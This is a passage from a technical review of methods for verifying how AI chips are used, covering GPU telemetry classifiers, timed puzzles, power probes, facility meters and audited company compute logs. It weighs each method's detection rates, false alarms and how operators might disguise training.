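| Two kinds of disguise from the last round, each left out in turn | 87% and 43% detected |

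The 95.2% average leaves out the last round. If all 20 kinds of disguise count equally, the average falls to 92.2%. Gargiulo and Kulp mistakenly cite the classifier's overall accuracy, 98.2%, as its average for disguises left out of the training examples.

A classifier trained only on undisguised work missed one kind of disguise every time. In the last round, up to 94% of the disguised work escaped the previous round's classifier, but after retraining on examples, the classifier caught all of it. A regulator would therefore have to keep inventing disguises and retraining its classifier. Rahman and Tajdari compare the last round to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier, so the regulator would also have to keep it secret.

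Training on several GPUs was harder to disguise. The classifier detected 99.6% to 100% of it, even when the researchers left the disguise being tested out of the classifier's training data. They attribute this to the traffic between chips. The result is encouraging for rules about large models, since nobody trains those on a single chip.

### From one type of GPU to another

A regulator will not have examples from every type of chip. Rahman and Tajdari held out each of nine GPU models in turn, training the classifier on the other eight and testing it on the one held out. It was right every time for eight of the models and more than 99% of the time for the B200.

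Transfer was weaker when all the examples came from one GPU model, especially when that model was a consumer chip and the test used a data-centre chip. The researchers consider this irrelevant to governance, because a regulator can collect examples from many chips. That seems right for chips already on the market, but there is less evidence for a new generation of data-centre chips, because the examples used for the B200 test included two consumer chips of the same generation.

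*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a separate 2026 study, takes another approach to unfamiliar work. Its verifier learns only what language-model training looks like and measures how far each new power recording is from that pattern. After learning from Meta's Llama models, it recognised the training of Alibaba's Qwen models. Inference and the training of an image classifier were much farther from the pattern. The training of BERT, an older kind of language model, was close to the boundary between language-model training and other work.

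Such a verifier doesn't need examples of every permitted use of a chip, but someone still has to decide how close a match must be. The study used a single GPU.

### When few chips are training

The effect of a 3.06% false-alarm rate depends on how many of the monitored chips are training. Suppose a verifier monitors 10,000 GPUs, of which 100 are training and 9,900 are doing something else.

- Training chips flagged: 100 × 98.9% ≈ 99
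- Other chips flagged: 9,900 × 3.06% ≈ 303

The verifier receives 402 flags, and only 99 of them, about a quarter, are correct. If 5,000 of the chips were training, the same classifier would produce 4,945 correct flags and 153 false ones, so 97% would be correct.

The general formula, where p is the share of chips that are training, is:

Share of flags that are correct = (detection rate × p) ÷ (detection rate × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p))

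Overall accuracy hides this problem. In the first fleet, a useless classifier that never flagged anything would still be right 99% of the time.

The 303 false flags may be a nuisance if the verifier only asks the operator for an explanation, but the scheme would quickly lose support if each one led to an inspection or a report about an innocent cloud customer. The false-flag rate is not much below the 5% that worried Heim and colleagues. Even a correct flag doesn't prove a violation, because most training is legal and the classifier does not measure how large the run is.

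### Pooling readings over time and chips

The example assumes the verifier checks each chip once. A day contains 2,880 30-second windows, and at a false-alarm rate of 3.06% the classifier would flag about 88 of them on a chip that was never used for training. A verifier who monitors chips continuously therefore has to combine results across windows.

A simple rule would be to flag a chip only if at least three out of five windows look like training. If the errors were independent of each other, the chance of three or more false alarms would be:

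10 × 0.0306³ × 0.9694² + two much smaller terms ≈ 0.00027

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three windows out of five. The false-alarm rate falls from 3.06% to about 0.03%, so the classifier would wrongly flag about three chips that aren't training instead of 303. It would still catch nearly all of the 100 training chips. Five windows take two and a half minutes, and a verifier looking for a run that lasts weeks could wait much longer.

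But the errors are probably not independent. A chip that serves one unusual model all night will produce similar readings throughout, so a classifier that mistakes the first window for training may well mistake the rest. In the extreme case, where each chip's job is either always or never mistaken for training, five windows are no better than one and the 303 false flags remain. The actual number of false flags is presumably between three and 303, and only tests on real fleets can show where. Overlapping windows would make the errors even less independent, because neighbouring windows share half their readings.

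Pooling results across chips has the same strength and weakness. If 100 chips work on one training job, the classifier should flag about 99 of them, compared with about three out of 100 chips doing permitted work. Even a detection rate of 43% would be easy to distinguish from 3%. But 100 chips serving the same model do nearly the same thing, so the classifier might flag all of them or none, and it might miss every chip in a disguised run for the same reason. The verifier also needs to know which chips are working on the same job, and usually has to rely on the operator's job records for this.

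Averaging telemetry over a long period, such as a whole day, might hide a short violation. Kimpson points out that a verifier may watch a GPU for hours, and that a violation can start and stop within a recording of declared work. Missing a short violation matters less under a rule about very large runs than under a rule against any training at all.

### Timing the chip instead of reading its counters

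The results so far assume that the counters are honest. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, drop this assumption and allow for both the GPU and its host computer giving false answers. Their verifier sends the GPU a puzzle, checks the solution and measures how long it took. A chip that is busy with other work takes longer. They tested four kinds of puzzle:

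- **Random search.** The chip tries one input after another until a calculation gives a result below a set target. The time depends partly on luck, so the verifier needs many samples.
- **Repeated squaring.** The chip squares a very large number again and again. Each step needs the previous result, so extra chips can't speed up the chain and the timing is much more regular.
- **Matrix multiplication.** This uses the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI models.
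- **Memory check.** The verifier first fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data. At unpredictable moments it then asks for a calculation that needs the data. If the data is no longer in the GPU's own memory, the reply arrives late.

Monfared and colleagues ran the puzzles alongside language models on an H100 and on a T4, an older and smaller data-centre chip. Larger models generally delayed the solutions more. The memory check gave the clearest result. With 60 gigabytes of random data on the H100, replies took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host computer's memory instead of the GPU's. A 72-billion-parameter model used so much GPU memory that some of the data had to be moved out, and the delay made this detectable.

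The first three methods need the chip to keep solving puzzles, which uses power and slows the operator's own work. The memory check takes almost no power or time, but it occupies memory. On a standard 80-gigabyte H100, 60 gigabytes of random data would leave only 20 for the operator's work. The check therefore looks best suited to chips that the operator has declared idle, since an honest operator would not be using that memory anyway.

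None of the tests showed that the puzzles could be used to distinguish training from inference. Monfared and colleagues did not set thresholds for what counts as a late reply or report how often the method would be wrong. Their hardware identification method can distinguish between GPU models but not between two GPUs of the same model, so a correct and punctual reply does not show which chip produced it.

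### Checking the size of a model

WAVE, described in a paper for the 2026 ASPLOS computing conference, uses much more detailed counters to answer the narrower question of whether a model is at least as large, or at most as large, as its operator claims (the code and data are in sept-usc's *Wave*). A customer paying for a large model could use the first check to find out whether a cloud company has substituted a smaller one.

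WAVE works because the sizes of a model's matrices determine how many operations the chip performs and how much data it loads. It records these amounts during inference and searches for a model that would explain them. If it finds one smaller than the claimed minimum, the claim may be false. The researchers tested WAVE on three types of GPU, including the H100, with claims 25% above and below the true size.

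This could help a verifier who has to estimate FLOP, since the number of parameters is one of the two inputs that developers prefer to keep secret. But WAVE covers only inference and was not designed to recognise training. It is also slow because it needs NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, a tool for programmers studying their code in detail. Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead at 1,200% to 5,300%, so work that normally takes a minute would take 13 to 54 minutes.

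An operator could not run a data centre that way, but a verifier could profile a sample of requests. Profiling one request in a thousand would add roughly 1% to 5% to total computing time if the requests were of similar length.

| Method | What it helps to establish | Must the chip's counters be honest? | Burden on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVML classifier | Whether a chip is training | Yes | Practically none |
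| Timed puzzles | Whether a chip is busy or its memory is in use | No | Constant extra work, or a large share of the memory |
| WAVE | Whether a model's size matches a claim | Yes | 13 to 54 times the normal running time while profiling |

### False readings and small test systems

The counters are the weakest point of the NVML classifier because the operator's own software reads them. Gargiulo and Kulp observe that no improvement to the classifier can help if the readings are false. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their results apply only if the verifier can trust the counters, the connection that carries the readings and the monitoring software. That would require signed readings from protected hardware, which does not yet exist in the necessary form.

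Even readings that nobody has tampered with can be inaccurate. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that NVIDIA documents the accuracy of power readings, plus or minus 5%, only for two old generations of chips, and gives no accuracy for the counter that records total energy on the A100's generation. Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML with a smart plug on a desktop computer and found that, during undisguised work, a rise of 1 watt in the NVML reading went with a rise of 0.97 watts at the plug. That is reassuring, but it covers only one consumer GPU. Errors of a few per cent should matter little for classifying work by its patterns, but more for calculating FLOP from energy.

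The test systems were also far smaller than the ones that matter most. No run used more than eight GPUs, all in one server, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. Rahman and Tajdari expect training across many servers to remain distinctive because the chips have to communicate so much, but they haven't tested this.

The selection of permitted work in the tests may be a bigger problem. It left out large data-processing jobs and inference for many simultaneous users, which is how a public chatbot runs. Both are among the most common workloads a verifier would see in a real data centre. Nobody knows how often the classifier would mistake them for training, so the 303 false flags in the example could be 50 or 1,000. The classifier also has to choose a single label for reinforcement learning, which mixes training with inference.

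All nine GPU models came from NVIDIA. An agreement between the United States and China would also have to cover Huawei's chips, and Google and Amazon design their own AI chips. Chips from these companies have their own counters, so researchers would have to collect new examples for each before they could say whether the method works on them.

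## Measuring power outside the operator's control

A verifier can measure power without relying on the operator's software, which reads the NVML counters, by clamping a current sensor to a chip's power cable or metering the building's electricity supply. Because computing takes electricity, an operator generally has to alter the computation to change these readings, and doing so can make the work slower or less efficient.

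### A sensor the verifier owns

Inspectors could fit external sensors to chips already in use. Baker and colleagues think such devices are also easier to secure than features inside an AI chip, because their makers can put security first and the verifier can choose a supplier it trusts.

The sensor still has to sit in the operator's building. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would need physical access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site, and that the probe would need protection against tampering.

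The verifier must also decide how many sensors to install. Baker and colleagues think small margins of error might require one for every data-centre AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Installing one per server rack would require far fewer sensors but produce larger errors. They consider external devices most suitable where it doesn't matter much if a small fraction of the computing goes undeclared. That probably means the early years of an agreement, before better algorithms allow a developer to do more with the same undeclared chips.

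### What a power reading leaves out

Power is a poor measure of how many operations a chip has performed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* starts from a simple relation:

Power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead is electricity the chip uses regardless of the arithmetic, for example through leakage in its circuits. A meter measures only the total, and the verifier doesn't know any of the three quantities on the right.

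In tests on an NVIDIA A100, the energy used per operation varied by a factor of about 25. Most of the difference came from the number format, since arithmetic on long numbers takes more energy than arithmetic on short ones. The values also matter, because some make more of the chip's transistors switch than others. Even within a single 16-bit format, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two, so the same amount of electricity could power a declared job or one twice as large.

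The researchers calculated how much undeclared computing a verifier could miss if they knew only the total energy and the declared number format. They put the maximum between 0.41 and 1.16 times the chip's capacity over the period. The lower figure comes from test runs and the higher one from a worst-case calculation. The result can exceed 1 because capacity means the number of operations possible in the declared format, and the chip runs some other formats faster.

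A verifier could reduce the uncertainty by re-running the declared work and measuring its energy use. If the verifier also knew the chip's clock speed, the worst case would fall to about 0.34, but no method of checking clock speed is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the worst case stays at about 1. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's overhead bring it down to 0.059.

Even 0.059 would be too much for some rules. For 100,000 H100s, it would equal 5,900 chips, which at peak speed could complete the hypothetical 6 × 10^24 FLOP run in about 12 days. This comparison is rough because the measurements come from individual A100s and the researchers have no formula yet for a whole facility. They also read the energy from the chip's own counter, whereas a meter on the power feed would include cooling and power-supply losses, which would widen the uncertainty.

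A verifier can learn more about the kind of work from how the power changes over time than from the total. Three studies from 2026 use these changes to look for training. Two measured the current in one GPU's power cable, and one simulated a meter for a whole facility.

### A probe on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski probe, a loop that fits around a cable and picks up the magnetic field of the current inside. It responds to changes in the current but not to its steady level, so it can't measure total energy. They clamped it around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, hosted by Amodo Design, and took about 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time.

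The researchers recorded 17 openly published language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each model ran inference and three kinds of training, ten times each, which gave 680 recordings. Another 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, copying memory and sitting idle. All 930 recordings were genuine, meaning nobody had tried to disguise the work.

The researchers used two random forests in turn, as in the NVML study. The 30 features describe the shape and frequencies of the signal but not its absolute strength. The classifier was right 97% of the time on models absent from its training examples. A classifier that always output "training" would have been right 55% of the time, because 510 of the 930 recordings were of training.

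The clearest sign of training is the brief, deep drop in current during the parameter update, a step that inference does not have. During the update, the chip's arithmetic circuits spend much of their time waiting for memory. The remaining signal consists mostly of slow variations, whereas an idle chip produces mostly fast electrical noise. This difference helps a classifier distinguish an update from a pause.

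A cheaper sensor might be nearly as accurate. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only to about 95%.

The researchers also made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, using four strategies. To test the classifier on unfamiliar disguises, they held out each strategy in turn and trained it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the strategies, but only 48% to 88% under the other, which was similar to a disguise that had cut the NVML classifier's detection rate to 43%. Adding a test for the drop during the update raised detection under this strategy to at least 98%, but the test caused some false alarms on recordings that the researchers had not used to calibrate it.

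Disguising the training also slowed it. Throughput fell by 28% to 69% in the four models with reported figures, so a run would take between 1.4 and 3.3 times as long.

These results come from one chip, and the inference recordings cover only the reading of prompts. A chatbot's chips also generate text, which loads the hardware differently. Kimpson later applied two published versions of the classifier to his own recordings from an H200. One version flagged all of the permitted prompt reading as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of it but completely missed one of the runs that contained hidden training. A verifier could not have known in advance which mistake to expect.

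### Learning only the permitted work

Kimpson tested an approach that needs no examples of forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart had suggested that inspectors with temporary access to an operator's machines could record each permitted workload, then watch for anything that looked different. Kimpson found no earlier study that had tried this with sensors outside the chip.

He clamped the same kind of probe to an H200 at Amodo Design and recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings a second. The permitted work was idling, reading prompts and generating text, all with one small language model (168 million parameters). Other recordings contained open training, disguised training and non-AI work.

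His detector is an isolation forest, a collection of decision trees that divide the recordings of permitted work at random points. It takes fewer divisions to isolate an unusual new five-second window than one that resembles those recordings, so the unusual window gets a higher score. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of the windows in separate recordings of permitted work exceeded it.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training under all five kinds of disguise he tried. For continuous monitoring, he started a new window every second and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows were above the threshold. On the test day, this monitor found all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted inference, the shortest of which lasted about five seconds. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began. For episodes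 that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

These detection rates are higher than the classifiers', but the tests were different. Kimpson did not include the disguise that had caused the most trouble in the two earlier studies, and none of his disguises adapted to his detector. He also measured most of the detection rates on recordings he had used to develop the method. Only the false-alarm rates and the continuous monitoring results come from the separate test day.

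An alarm shows only that the work differed from what the operator declared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, and its scores could not distinguish that work from training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry and may turn out to have an innocent cause. The monitor suits an agreement that requires operators to declare everything they run. It would be less suited to a rule against large training runs, because most of the undeclared work it flagged might be legal.

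### Making a sound reference recording

The weak point of this method is the reference, the set of recordings that define permitted work. Some of these recordings train the detector to recognize permitted work, and others set the threshold. Mistakes in the two groups have very different effects.

Inspectors might forget to record an idle chip for either purpose. When Kimpson left idling out of both sets, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. This made the monitor useless, but the verifier would notice the problem immediately.

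The more dangerous mistake was to use idling to set the threshold without also including it in the detector's training data. The detector then scored idling as very unusual, which raised the threshold above the scores for AI training. This monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work, so to the verifier the results would have looked the same as if the monitor worked perfectly and the operator had hidden nothing.

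An operator could also spoil the reference deliberately by running forbidden work while inspectors were recording. In Kimpson's experiments, a small amount of training in the recordings was enough to make the monitor miss some hidden training, again without causing alarms on permitted work. He therefore wants inspectors to witness the recording under conditions that prevent the operator from training. Designers of nuclear warhead inspections have a similar difficulty when they compare warheads with a reference item, because they must first show that the item is a genuine warhead.

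The verifier can test a monitor by running known training on the chip. The working monitor flagged every window of ordinary training, while the one with the badly set threshold flagged 0.17% of them. But a monitor that passes this test may still miss disguised training, which may look much more like permitted work. The test training therefore has to be about as hard to recognise as the training the verifier is worried about.

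Inspectors also need recordings from more than one day. A short reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of text generation from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of its own session. Even with the full reference, the hidden training closest to permitted work scored as low as 0.658, just above the threshold of 0.629.

All of this work used one small model on one chip. A commercial operator runs many models under changing demand and updates them often, and each new kind of workload could need its own recordings. Kimpson did not test how quickly the amount of recording needed would grow.

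### From one GPU to ten thousand

On the test day, Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That sounds infrequent, but a verifier would be monitoring many chips. At the same rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce:

10,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 1,100 alarms an hour

No inspectorate could investigate that many false alarms. For the total to fall to one a day, each GPU could cause only one every 240,000 hours, or about 27 years.

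The figure of 1,100 is also very uncertain. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the single alarm occurred while it was idle. The chip generated text for the remaining 0.475 hours without an alarm, but that is too short to show that alarms are rare. If alarms occur independently, T hours without one gives a 95% upper limit of about 3 ÷ T alarms per hour. For 0.475 hours, the limit is 6.3 per hour, or 63,000 per hour for 10,000 busy GPUs. The true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to that limit. The test day also included no permitted prompt reading.

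By the same formula, a verifier would need about 720,000 GPU-hours of testing without an alarm to demonstrate a rate of one false alarm per 240,000 GPU-hours. The test could, for example, run permitted work on 1,000 GPUs for 30 days.

A verifier looking for large runs could ignore isolated alarms. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, about three of the 10,000 GPUs would be in alarm at any moment, but training on 1,000 GPUs should set off around 1,000 alarms at once. As with the NVML classifier, this works only if false alarms on different chips are independent. They might not be, since a software update could make thousands of chips look unusual at the same time.

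### One meter for a whole facility

A meter on the facility's electricity supply avoids the need for thousands of probes. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues tested this idea entirely on simulated power data, so their detection rates show how well the method works only if the simulation is accurate.

Unlike the probe, the meter relies on the way power draw rises and falls during training. Power rises while the chips in a large run compute and falls by about 30% while they exchange gradients. Each cycle takes roughly a second, and the simulation covered 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second.

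Chips in a training run raise and lower their power draw together, so their swings add up. If 10,000 chips work in step, the facility's power swings 10,000 times as much as one chip's. If the chips vary randomly and independently, their changes partly cancel out, and the combined variation is only about 100 times that of one chip (the square root of 10,000). Inference is closer to the second case because requests arrive and finish at different times.

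A training run's rhythm drifts, so a verifier cannot just look for a signal at exactly one cycle per second. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheated GPU or congested network link can slow the entire run for seconds or hours. In the simulation, a standard test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of training runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59% of those whose rhythm typically wandered by 0.1 cycles per second and 23% of those whose rhythm typically wandered by 0.4.

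Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method developed for following the sound of ships with sonar, which astronomers have also used to search for gravitational waves. It works as follows:

1. The software cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping segments of 16 seconds.
2. In each segment it measures the strength of the signal at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, and divides each by the median for that segment.
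3. It looks for a path through the recording, with one frequency per segment. A path gains points where the signal is strong and loses one point for each step to a neighbouring frequency.
4. It compares the score of the best path with a threshold from recordings of permitted work.

The score is:

Score = (sum of ln(strength ÷ median) − number of frequency steps) ÷ number of segments

A signal about 2.7 times as strong as the median gains one point, because ln(2.7) ≈ 1. A training run's signal stays strong as its rhythm drifts, so a path can follow it and lose only a few points. In inference, the strongest frequency tends to jump around at random, so a path that follows it loses more points than it gains. There are about 10^49 possible paths, but the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without checking them individually.

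When the operator did not try to hide them, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from a single five-minute recording, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It detected all of them unless the drift was very large.

In the simulation, a meter taking two readings a second was fast enough, provided that each reading covered no more than half a second. When each reading averaged the power over a full second, detection fell to about 32%, because the high and low parts of a cycle largely cancelled out.

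### Watching for a whole day

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% per recording would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest facility, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. The researchers therefore combined the evidence from successive recordings.

For each recording, the test calculated p, the share of training-free recordings with a score at least as high. It then multiplied together the values of 1 ÷ (2√p) for successive recordings and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. A recording with p = 1% multiplies the product by 5, so five in a row give 3,125. A typical recording from an honest facility has p near 50% and multiplies the product by about 0.7. In theory, this keeps the false-alarm rate below 0.1% however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms.

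The researchers also tried eight ways to conceal the run by changing its schedule or mixing it with other work. Most had little effect, and in 43 of 46 settings the method still detected at least 95% of the training. The strongest form of concealment hid up to 73% of five-minute recordings. The method still caught at least 87% of these runs over a full day at the 0.1% false-alarm rate. It found 44% within the first hour and 75% within six hours.

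For nearly all of the runs that escaped detection, the evidence did not grow on average over time, so the same test would probably never have flagged them, however long it ran. An operator who used this form of concealment might therefore escape detection for an entire training run, depending on the run's rhythm.

Concealment also made training less efficient. In experiments with a 30-million-parameter language model on an A100, the operator needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. The method that was hardest to detect needed 93% more, which better tuning reduced to 81%. If the 93% increase also applied to the hypothetical 6 × 10^24 FLOP run, the total would rise to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and 10,000 H100s would take about 45 days instead of 23. But nobody knows whether the increase would be similar for frontier models, which are much larger than the one tested.

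### Where the simulation may mislead

The simulated training came from a published model that Ko and Zhu built to study how AI data centres affect power grids. They based it on published measurements of GPUs and data centres, but could not check it against detailed power readings from whole facilities because companies keep those private. The model did not cover inference, so Kimpson and colleagues wrote their own inference model, which they have not compared with measurements. The false-alarm rates depend on the inference model, which makes them less certain than the detection rates.

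Other activity can have the same rhythm as training. The researchers simulated five examples, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle, inference requests that arrived at regular intervals, and a chip's own power-control system switching up and down. Three classifiers labelled each of the five as training at least 97% of the time. A verifier could keep a list of known signals for each building, as gravitational-wave observatories do for their instruments, but would need access to the hardware to compile it. Permitted fine-tuning could also trigger the alarm, since the meter does not show how large a model is or what it is for.

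The size of the hidden run may matter even more. In the main simulations, the training run accounted for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power. The researchers reduced that share to as little as 20% in some tests, but filled the remainder with other training and fine-tuning instead of inference, so these tests don't show whether the meter could find a small run in a facility that mostly serves customers. In the earlier example of 5,000 chips hidden among 100,000, training would account for about 5% of the load.

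Energy storage could also weaken the signal. Data centres may install batteries or similar equipment to help the grid by smoothing their demand, and this could remove the rhythm before it reaches the meter. The verifier could put a meter between the storage and the chips, but if the storage is inside the racks, the verifier would again need many sensors.

### Chip, rack or facility

| Study | Sensor position | Data | Main result | Sensors for 10,000 GPUs |
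|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One GPU's power cables | Real, from one H200 | 97% accuracy on unfamiliar models | 10,000 |
| Kimpson | One GPU's power cables | Real, from one H200 | At least 99.9% of prohibited windows flagged, one alarm in 8.8 hours | 10,000, plus reference recordings |
| Kimpson and colleagues | The facility's electricity supply | Simulated | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected, with 1% false alarms | One, if all the GPUs share a supply |

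The evidence for the probes is stronger because the researchers measured real hardware, but the probes would cost much more to use on a large scale, because of both the installation and the volume of data. Each of Kimpson's probes produces about 35 gigabytes of readings a day, or roughly 350 terabytes a day for 10,000 GPUs. A facility meter that takes 20 readings a second produces less than 4 megabytes a day at the same precision. The verifier could process the probes' readings on site and keep only the scores, but it would then have to protect the computers that did the processing.

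The cheapest arrangement might be to run the facility meter continuously and send inspectors with probes when it raised an alarm. The inspectors could look for the parameter update on individual chips, which would help to distinguish training from, say, a regular pattern of customer requests, though a run could end before they arrived. A sensor on each rack would be a compromise between metering the whole facility and probing individual chips, but none of the three studies tested one.

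### The missing test

Nobody has yet shown that these methods work in a real facility with many GPUs. Tests on a single chip cannot show this, because a single chip has no others to wait for. On one A100, the cycle of training steps changed the power by only a few watts out of about 370, but the facility method depends on a drop of about 30% across many chips at once. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on several GPUs with an external meter, but say the necessary hardware and experimental set-up are not currently available.

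A useful test would measure the power used by the same work with probes on individual chips and meters on the racks and the building's supply. This would show how much of the signal remains after passing through the power supplies, cooling and other equipment between the chips and the outside meter. The test should include training runs that use only a small part of the facility, and several weeks of ordinary customer traffic during which models and software change. The customer traffic is particularly important because, for the days when the researchers tested for false alarms, the three studies together contain less than an hour of real measurements of a chip generating text.

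## Company compute logs and how to check them

When a meter or probe raises an alarm, an inspector has to compare the reading with some account of what the chips were supposed to be doing, and the obvious one is the company's own record of its jobs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log everything their chips do, publish a summary every two weeks and have an outside auditor verify it.

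The proposal would support rules about how a company divides its compute. IFP describes "pacing" as moving compute and staff away from dangerous kinds of automated AI research and towards, for example, inference and new applications. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies could be required to spend all their compute on inference during a temporary pause. To enforce rules like these, a regulator would need to know what share of a company's chips was doing research, which it could not work out from the FLOP total for a single model.

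### A log of every GPU-hour

Each entry in the log covers one workload and records its GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time window. The other details depend on the kind of work:

- **R&D.** The company records who owns the job, the code and datasets, the person or AI agent that started it, and any further jobs it launched.
- **External inference.** This is work for customers. The entry gives the model, the number of tokens, the customer's account key and whether the output later feeds into training.
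- **Internal inference.** Staff and internal systems also use the company's models. These entries include a link to any AI research jobs that the model launched.
- **Monitoring.** Some models watch others for misuse, and the entry identifies the workload they were watching.

The company would also keep transcripts of what its models read and wrote, except when it had promised a customer not to store them. An auditor could not later read conversations the company had not stored.

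An auditor can use the token counts for a simple check on inference. A model uses about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, so the auditor can estimate how much compute the recorded tokens required and ask about GPU-hours that seem far too high for that estimate.

### From the log to a published split

The company next converts its different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and adds up the hours. AI systems and staff then classify each workload as "capabilities" or "non-capabilities". Capabilities work is anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. It includes experimenting on algorithms, producing or filtering training data, training better models, and running internal inference that supports any of these.

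Finally, the company estimates how much compute was idle, which covers spare chips kept ready for failures, downtime and new racks not yet in use. Dean and Larsen give this example of the result:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the output also used for training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% |
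| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The numbers are illustrative and do not describe a particular company. Elsewhere, Dean and Larsen put capabilities work in this example at 66%, apparently because they include the 2% that feeds back into training. In their example of a company that has slowed down, 20% of compute goes to capabilities work and 51% to customers.

The choice of conversion ratio can change these shares. NVIDIA's B300 has a peak speed of 2,250 trillion operations per second, about 2.3 times the H100's. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a steady utilisation of 21% for pre-training on B300s, or about 470 trillion operations per second, which is only about 1.2 times the 400 trillion that Meta achieved per H100 in one stage of training Llama 3. Suppose a company spends half its chip-hours on research with B300s and the other half serving customers with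 H100s. Research takes 70% of its compute if the ratio is 2.3 and 55% if it is 1.2. The two training runs used different models and software, so 1.2 is no fairer than 2.3 as a general rating of the B300, but the example shows why Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their ratios.

The published report would also include the method, an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects. The company would draw these projects at random, giving larger ones a higher chance of selection. If 10% of the compute labelled non-capabilities was really capabilities work, the chance of drawing at least one mislabelled project would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If the share was 1%, the chance would be 26%. This check takes little effort, but it works only if readers can recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

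Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it to financial reports or a law with stronger penalties. They accept that executives could still lie, or that staff could hide information from executives. But they expect that a chief executive and board would check the figures much more carefully if they had to answer for them.

### What a 6% error would allow

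Dean and Larsen do not think the basic scheme could verify a slowdown, because companies would then have much more reason to mislead the auditor. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. Their estimate is based on argument, and trials at real companies would have to show whether auditors could keep the error that low.

If the error is 6 percentage points of total compute, an auditor could easily confirm a fall in capabilities work from 66% to 20%. The true figure might be as high as 26%, which would still be a large reduction.

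The same error would be far too large for enforcing a ban on big training runs. In the earlier example of 100,000 H100s, even a 5% gap was enough for a 6 × 10^24 FLOP run in about 47 days. The scheme therefore suits a rule on the overall direction of a company's work better than it suits MIRI's limit on individual models.

### Reconciling a real training run

An auditor checks a log by calculating the same quantity from different records and looking for an explanation of any difference. Accountants call this reconciliation. In 2024, Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to try it.

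*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports a model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta's model card, a short information sheet released with the model, lists 30.84 million H100-hours of training. NVIDIA puts the H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, the 16-bit number format Meta used to calculate utilisation.

1. **Compute from the model:** 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This agrees with the total in the paper.
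2. **Maximum compute from the hardware:** 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.
3. **Implied utilisation:** 3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 1.1 × 10^26 ≈ 35%.

The result is plausible but slightly lower than Meta's own figures, which range from 38% to 43% for different stages of pre-training. The difference amounts to millions of chip-hours. At 400 trillion operations per second per chip, the rate for one of the stages on 16,384 chips, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would take 26.3 million chip-hours, which leaves 4.5 million of the reported hours unexplained.

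The more detailed estimate of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which allows for long texts, would take 28.2 million hours and reduce the gap to about 2.6 million. Hardware failures probably explain some of the rest. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics reports that the run averaged one failure every three hours over 54 days. After a failure, the software has to go back to the last checkpoint and repeat any work done since. The card's hours may also include later fine-tuning, which is not part of the 3.8 × 10^25.

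At the same speed, 2.6 million hours would be enough for about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, almost four times the limit in MIRI's proposed agreement, though nothing here suggests that Meta hid anything. Meta's public totals show that its account of Llama 3.1 405B is reasonable, but they are much too coarse to rule out another model trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. An auditor would need the individual job records to do that.

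The same calculation gives odder results for the two smaller models in the release. Assuming 15 trillion tokens for each, it implies utilisation of about 25% for the 70-billion-parameter model and 14% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The cause can't be determined from the card, which lists only total hours. An auditor would probably ask about the smallest model first.

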